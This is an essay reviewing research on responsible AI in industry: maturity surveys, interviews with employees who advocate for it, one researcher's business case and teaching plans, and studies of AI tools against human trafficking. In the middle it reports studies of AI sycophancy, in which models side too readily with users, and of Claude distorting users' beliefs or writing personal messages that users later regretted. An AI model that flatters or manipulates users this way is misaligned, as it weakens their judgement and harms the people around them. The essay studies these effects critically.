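According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often meet resistance from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some burn out from doing the work on top of their formal jobs, and others move to projects with better resources. The work seems to last longer where companies have made it part of the job. Several recent studies found that documenting and evaluating models had become part of some practitioners' performance targets, and that this kept them doing it even though it was laborious.

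For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024. Almost half saw responsible AI as a way to increase revenue, and only 13% said it slowed innovation. The researchers used their own five-level maturity model, with separate scores for organisational measures, such as governance and training, and for operational measures, which are the safeguards in place on AI systems.

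| Level | Organisational measures | Operational measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of organisations reached the top two levels for organisational measures, compared with 7% for operational ones. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may look better prepared than they are. The gap is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it because half-developed governance processes received partial credit, while safeguards received none until they were fully in operation. The executives also rated their own companies, and Accenture, a consulting firm, helped to write and fund the study.

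Reuel and colleagues took a simple average of their scores because they saw no objective way to decide which measures matter more. Vorvoreanu and colleagues advise against averaging. An average is hard to avoid when comparing 1,000 organisations, but it hides the weaknesses a single company most needs to know about. In this survey, a high score for cybersecurity could offset a low one for executive support.

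Two of the survey's results support Vorvoreanu's wider case for UX. The most common skills shortage was in human-centred design, where 32% of organisations said they had too few skilled people, compared with about 20% for each of the other skills. The weakest group of safeguards covered human interaction, including measures against overreliance. Reuel and colleagues also describe ongoing employee training as limited, even though 72% of companies called employees and end users critical to spotting and reducing risks.

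Neither the review nor the survey shows that companies with better training or more committed leaders cause less harm. In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster cites a study of large American companies in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted ethics codes but varied widely in whether they put them into practice. A company could similarly climb several levels of a maturity model by writing policies and appointing committees that never change a product.

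The pyramid also does not address how to persuade a leader who does not care about responsible AI. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners win support by pointing to customers' demands, the company's reputation and, especially in regulated industries, the law. Some companies hired staff and wrote policies only because they expected regulation. Arguments from profit are risky because a company persuaded that responsible AI is good for its brand may pay for publicity and neglect the work.

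## Persuading colleagues, and teaching others to do it

Winning over reluctant managers often falls to responsible AI (RAI) advocates, employees who press colleagues to do responsible AI work. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 of them, for just under an hour each on average. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight raised the subject in the course of their ordinary work.

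Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at the same company as Passi and Vorvoreanu, whom the paper lists as affiliated with Microsoft. These employees already knew the research group's reputation, which probably made them franker about difficult colleagues and indifferent leaders, but the results mostly reflect one company's habits. The six advocates from other organisations described much the same problems, but the researchers found them through existing contacts, so they may not be typical either.

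### Five challenges

Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies that advocates use against five challenges. Two of the challenges are about winning support for the work, and three arise once a team has agreed to do it.

Some colleagues are unaware of responsible AI, so advocates bring it up in relevant meetings, often with the story of an incident that embarrassed the company. They also adapt to their audience. One advocate showed executives a table of 50 gaps, every row red and marked "crawl", the lowest stage of a crawl-walk-run scale. When the executives asked to get to "walk", the advocate told them what staff and time it would take.

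Other colleagues accept the principles but don't see how they apply to their own product. To persuade them, advocates tie the work to business goals, for example by arguing that users' trust will set the product apart from competitors. They may also show a team that it has already started this work. One advocate told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible AI measure, because it protected people's privacy.

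Advocates also have to overcome a reputation for getting in the way. Some do this by avoiding the term "responsible AI". One UX researcher talks about good UX instead. Another advocate asks people to imagine three things happening a year from now and work out how to reduce the risk, without calling the exercise a harms workshop.

A willing team may still not know which risks its product has. Advocates gather people from several disciplines and put what they learn into a short document about that product. One advocate would rather spend an afternoon writing a page for a team than refer the team to the company's general guidance, because people come back from the guidance with so many questions.

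Finally, a team may know about a risk but be unsure how to deal with it. Advocates then look for small improvements, which one of them called "the next best thing", or ask each other for help. At one company, an existing community of advocates worked out how to review generative AI features when these began to ship.

The advocates described what they remembered doing. Duran and colleagues did not interview the people the advocates tried to persuade or measure whether any product changed, so the study cannot show which strategies work. Some strategies would be easy to test. For example, a company could give half its teams a page about their own product and the other half the general guidance, then compare how many known risks each group finds.

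### The cost to advocates

Many advocates found the work draining. One said that asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again" hurts a person's self-esteem. Another complained that leaders said they loved responsible AI but left it out of the company's formal objectives and gave people little recognition for it. None of the 22 had formal training in negotiation.

Advocates who draw on their own lives take an additional risk. One advocate who grew up in East Africa had found that personal stories persuade people. But when the same advocate gave an executive a business argument, prepared with managers' help, that the company should act because its customers cared, the executive "kept bringing it back to race and racism" and took it as an accusation.

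Some advocates have become more selective about whom they work with. One now works mainly with people who already care, which saves energy but means less help for the teams that most need persuading.

Duran and colleagues want companies to make advocacy part of people's jobs and reward it. One of the 14 strategies, calling a problem bad UX to get a team to fix it, makes this harder because the team's manager may never learn that responsible AI work took place or that it needs a budget.

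### Needed now, unnecessary later

The paper concludes that advocacy remains necessary even in companies with formal policies, but that companies should aim to make it unnecessary.

The case for advocates is that a policy can set requirements for a product but cannot specify how to meet them in every situation. Someone still has to help each team decide, for example, which measure of fairness to use. Policies make this work easier, because advocates can point to a review that a product must pass before launch. On this account, advocacy becomes unnecessary only when product teams can find, measure and reduce risks themselves, which is how Vorvoreanu's maturity model describes an advanced organisation.

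The conclusions are therefore compatible if one describes the present and the other sets a goal for the future. Advocates both persuade colleagues that the work matters and help with hard cases, and separating these roles makes the conclusions easier to reconcile. A company could make the persuasion unnecessary and still need the help, much as a company that takes security seriously still employs security specialists.

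Industry shows signs of moving towards the paper's goal. Deng and colleagues report that early studies of industry often described individual advocates who improvised, whereas studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles and routine procedures. But they also report that design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI are often insecure. A company that cut its advocates because it had written a policy would be acting on that goal before meeting the conditions for it.

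### Her business case

Vorvoreanu's commercial argument, that "responsible AI is good AI", resembles the one many advocates use. The short version she gave the Global Innovation Exchange in May 2026 depends on three steps, not all of which she stated:

1. AI that a company builds carelessly will harm its customers.
2. Customers who suffer harm will stop buying.
3. Losing those customers will cost the company more than building the product carefully.

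She says AI companies release products that don't work properly, and compares them to a carmaker in such a hurry that it leaves out the steering wheel. She says the car industry would never accept this.

The comparison works because everyone can see that the steering wheel is missing. It helps less with faults a buyer can't see, or with a car that protects its driver well but is unusually dangerous to pedestrians. Drivers might happily buy that car, so pedestrians would need someone other than the customer to protect them.

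The same is true of AI sold to companies. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including software that looks for forced labour in supply chains. One interviewee distinguished the risk to the corporation from the risk to the worker. A corporation that drops a suspect supplier protects its own reputation, but the supplier's workers may be no better off, so the software could satisfy every customer and still do little for the workers it is meant to help. Another interviewee, who worked on a commercial product, said that most companies don't care about the problem until investors press them, and that "we still need to drive revenue first".

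Harm that customers don't notice is a problem for the second step. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum, each describing a quarrel in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

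They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that did not flatter. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to apologise or make amends in other ways. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and the effect on making amends was modest. The result still counts against the business case, because the person who may be harmed is not the one using the model, and the user is satisfied with it.

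Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the AI assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more approval than average.

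Approval ratings stayed above average even when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They fell well below average when users had acted on what the assistant said or adopted its moral judgements, and these users often expressed regret. This suggests that customers do object to harm, as Vorvoreanu's argument requires, but only once they recognise it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because few people rate their conversations and ratings don't show whether customers will keep paying. Still, a company that relied only on approval ratings would keep some of the harmful behaviour.

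Her argument is strongest for failures that customers can see and trace to the product. An advocate can use it with a manager who cares only about sales, but it can't justify every part of responsible AI.

### Organising and public policy

Vorvoreanu looks to collective action and regulation as well as the market. When her interviewer asked how people outside traditional tech culture could influence the field, she recommended finding like-minded people, because "if you're alone, your voice can get lost". She said that things start to shift once there is a critical mass and "some form of organizing, of collective resistance". She also sees power in regulation, which people can influence by voting and taking part in public life. She did not present these points as answers to objections to her business case, but they are the best answers available in her own words.

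Policy can help people whom the market leaves out. An applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects is not the software company's customer but may be a voter, and a regulator can require tests for harm that no single user would notice. Policy does less for workers harmed in another country. Companies may also comply only formally. Deng and colleagues cite research on anti-discrimination law that found courts accepted firms' compliance procedures as evidence of good faith, even when the firms' underlying practices had not changed.

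Organising gives employees some protection, since a company can ignore one engineer more easily than 200. But they would not necessarily represent the public well. In a 2022 survey that Deng and colleagues review, Americans in general gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Both routes are also slow. Vorvoreanu said that some days she feels the fight for responsible AI may not be winnable, though she is convinced that it is "a fight worth fighting".

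### Her university teaching

Vorvoreanu teaches in the University of Washington's Master of Science in Technology Innovation, run by the Global Innovation Exchange. The institute has moved to Microsoft's campus in Redmond with a $42 million in-kind contribution from the company, according to Society + Technology at UW. A Microsoft employee is therefore teaching students on Microsoft's campus to question technology companies. This is a reason to ask how freely the students can criticise Microsoft in class, but it isn't evidence that they can't.

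Her years at Microsoft have changed what she wants to teach. She told the Exchange that academics like elegant theories that fit in a diagram, but decisions in industry are so messy that the diagrams seem "naive and disconnected". She would rather give students values that help them know where they stand. She has little interest in teaching technical skills, which she says go out of date in two weeks.

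She also plans much more discussion and debate, because she used to underestimate how much a career depends on influencing people who disagree. This would give students practice that the 22 advocates never had. But debate rewards whoever argues best, and a student who learns to win arguments can use the skill to get a dangerous product released early, so the plan depends heavily on the values taught alongside it.

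The first of those values is human autonomy. Vorvoreanu had drafted a syllabus that began with fairness, but about a week before the interview she decided to begin with autonomy and agency instead. People happily give up some autonomy to a dishwasher, she said, but those who delegate their critical thinking or ethical decisions may end up "less human".

Sharma and colleagues make a similar but more precise distinction, between losing a skill and losing control over what matters to you. A person who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost only a skill. The loss is more serious when people's judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. In about 50 cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases support Vorvoreanu's concern but don't show how common the problem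 is.

Appropriate reliance on an assistant does not guarantee autonomy. If an assistant gives consistently good advice about whether to forgive a friend, a user who always follows it may be relying on it sensibly but no longer making up her own mind. Vorvoreanu faces a small version of this problem because she hopes to "instill a set of values" in students whose first topic is thinking for themselves. Debate may help if students are free to argue against her.

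### Whether procedure can replace judgement

Her distrust of diagrams is surprising, since she worked on the HAX Toolkit and a pyramid-shaped maturity model. The best case for such tools is that engineers can have good values and still not know what to do in their daily work. A guideline can remind them to disclose how often a system fails, and they can use it without being skilled debaters. Written material also helps people with little power. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that sympathetic managers need "a tangible thing", such as a one-page summary, before they can take a concern to their own bosses.

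The best argument for values is that somebody has usually made the most important choice before a procedure begins. Guidelines on how an AI feature should behave are of little use to a team that should be asking, in Vorvoreanu's words, "Should we even build this?" People also have to decide what to do when two guidelines conflict, or when a product raises a problem that no guideline covers.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study is a useful test because most of their interviewees were already committed to a good cause but still disagreed about what it required. One worked on a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore had no accounts, collected no internet addresses and included a button for leaving quickly. Another, an investigator, wanted to combine as much data as possible to find victims and considered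 strict data protection a hindrance. A rule to "respect privacy" would not have settled the disagreement, because the investigator believed that protecting the data they held was enough.

The investigator's procedure was to label, audit and validate the data. It included checks for bias and unreliable sources, but no step for deciding whether anyone should have collected the data at all. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a checklist alone may be too rigid for decisions like these.

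Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews also suggest that good values are not enough. One interviewee had little to say about the risk of racial profiling, perhaps because the work had never required an answer. Another believed that a tool for detecting forced labour needed long contact with the people it would affect, but had neither the money nor the authority to arrange it, and lost motivation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four ways a concern can disappear: nobody notices it, something else outweighs it, those who care can't act on it or leave it to others, or the finished system includes only part of it. Better values might help with the first two, but the others require resources, clear responsibilities and people who maintain the system after its designers leave.

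They therefore recommend that teams record their reasoning, including the objections they heard and the options they rejected, and that institutions give affected people a lasting say in design. This would require teams to exercise judgement without dictating what they decide. The study can't show that the approach would work, since it is based on 14 people's accounts and includes no survivors or workers.

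A class like Vorvoreanu's could use one of the study's cases to practise arguing for a decision and explaining it to others. A research team was building a screening tool for workers and had to decide whether to store their photographs to help tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team refused because it thought the photographs could put workers at risk. Students could argue the case, write their decision and reasons on one page, and give it to a group that had not heard the debate. If that group can't tell why the photographs were left out, a future engineer may not understand either, and may well add them.
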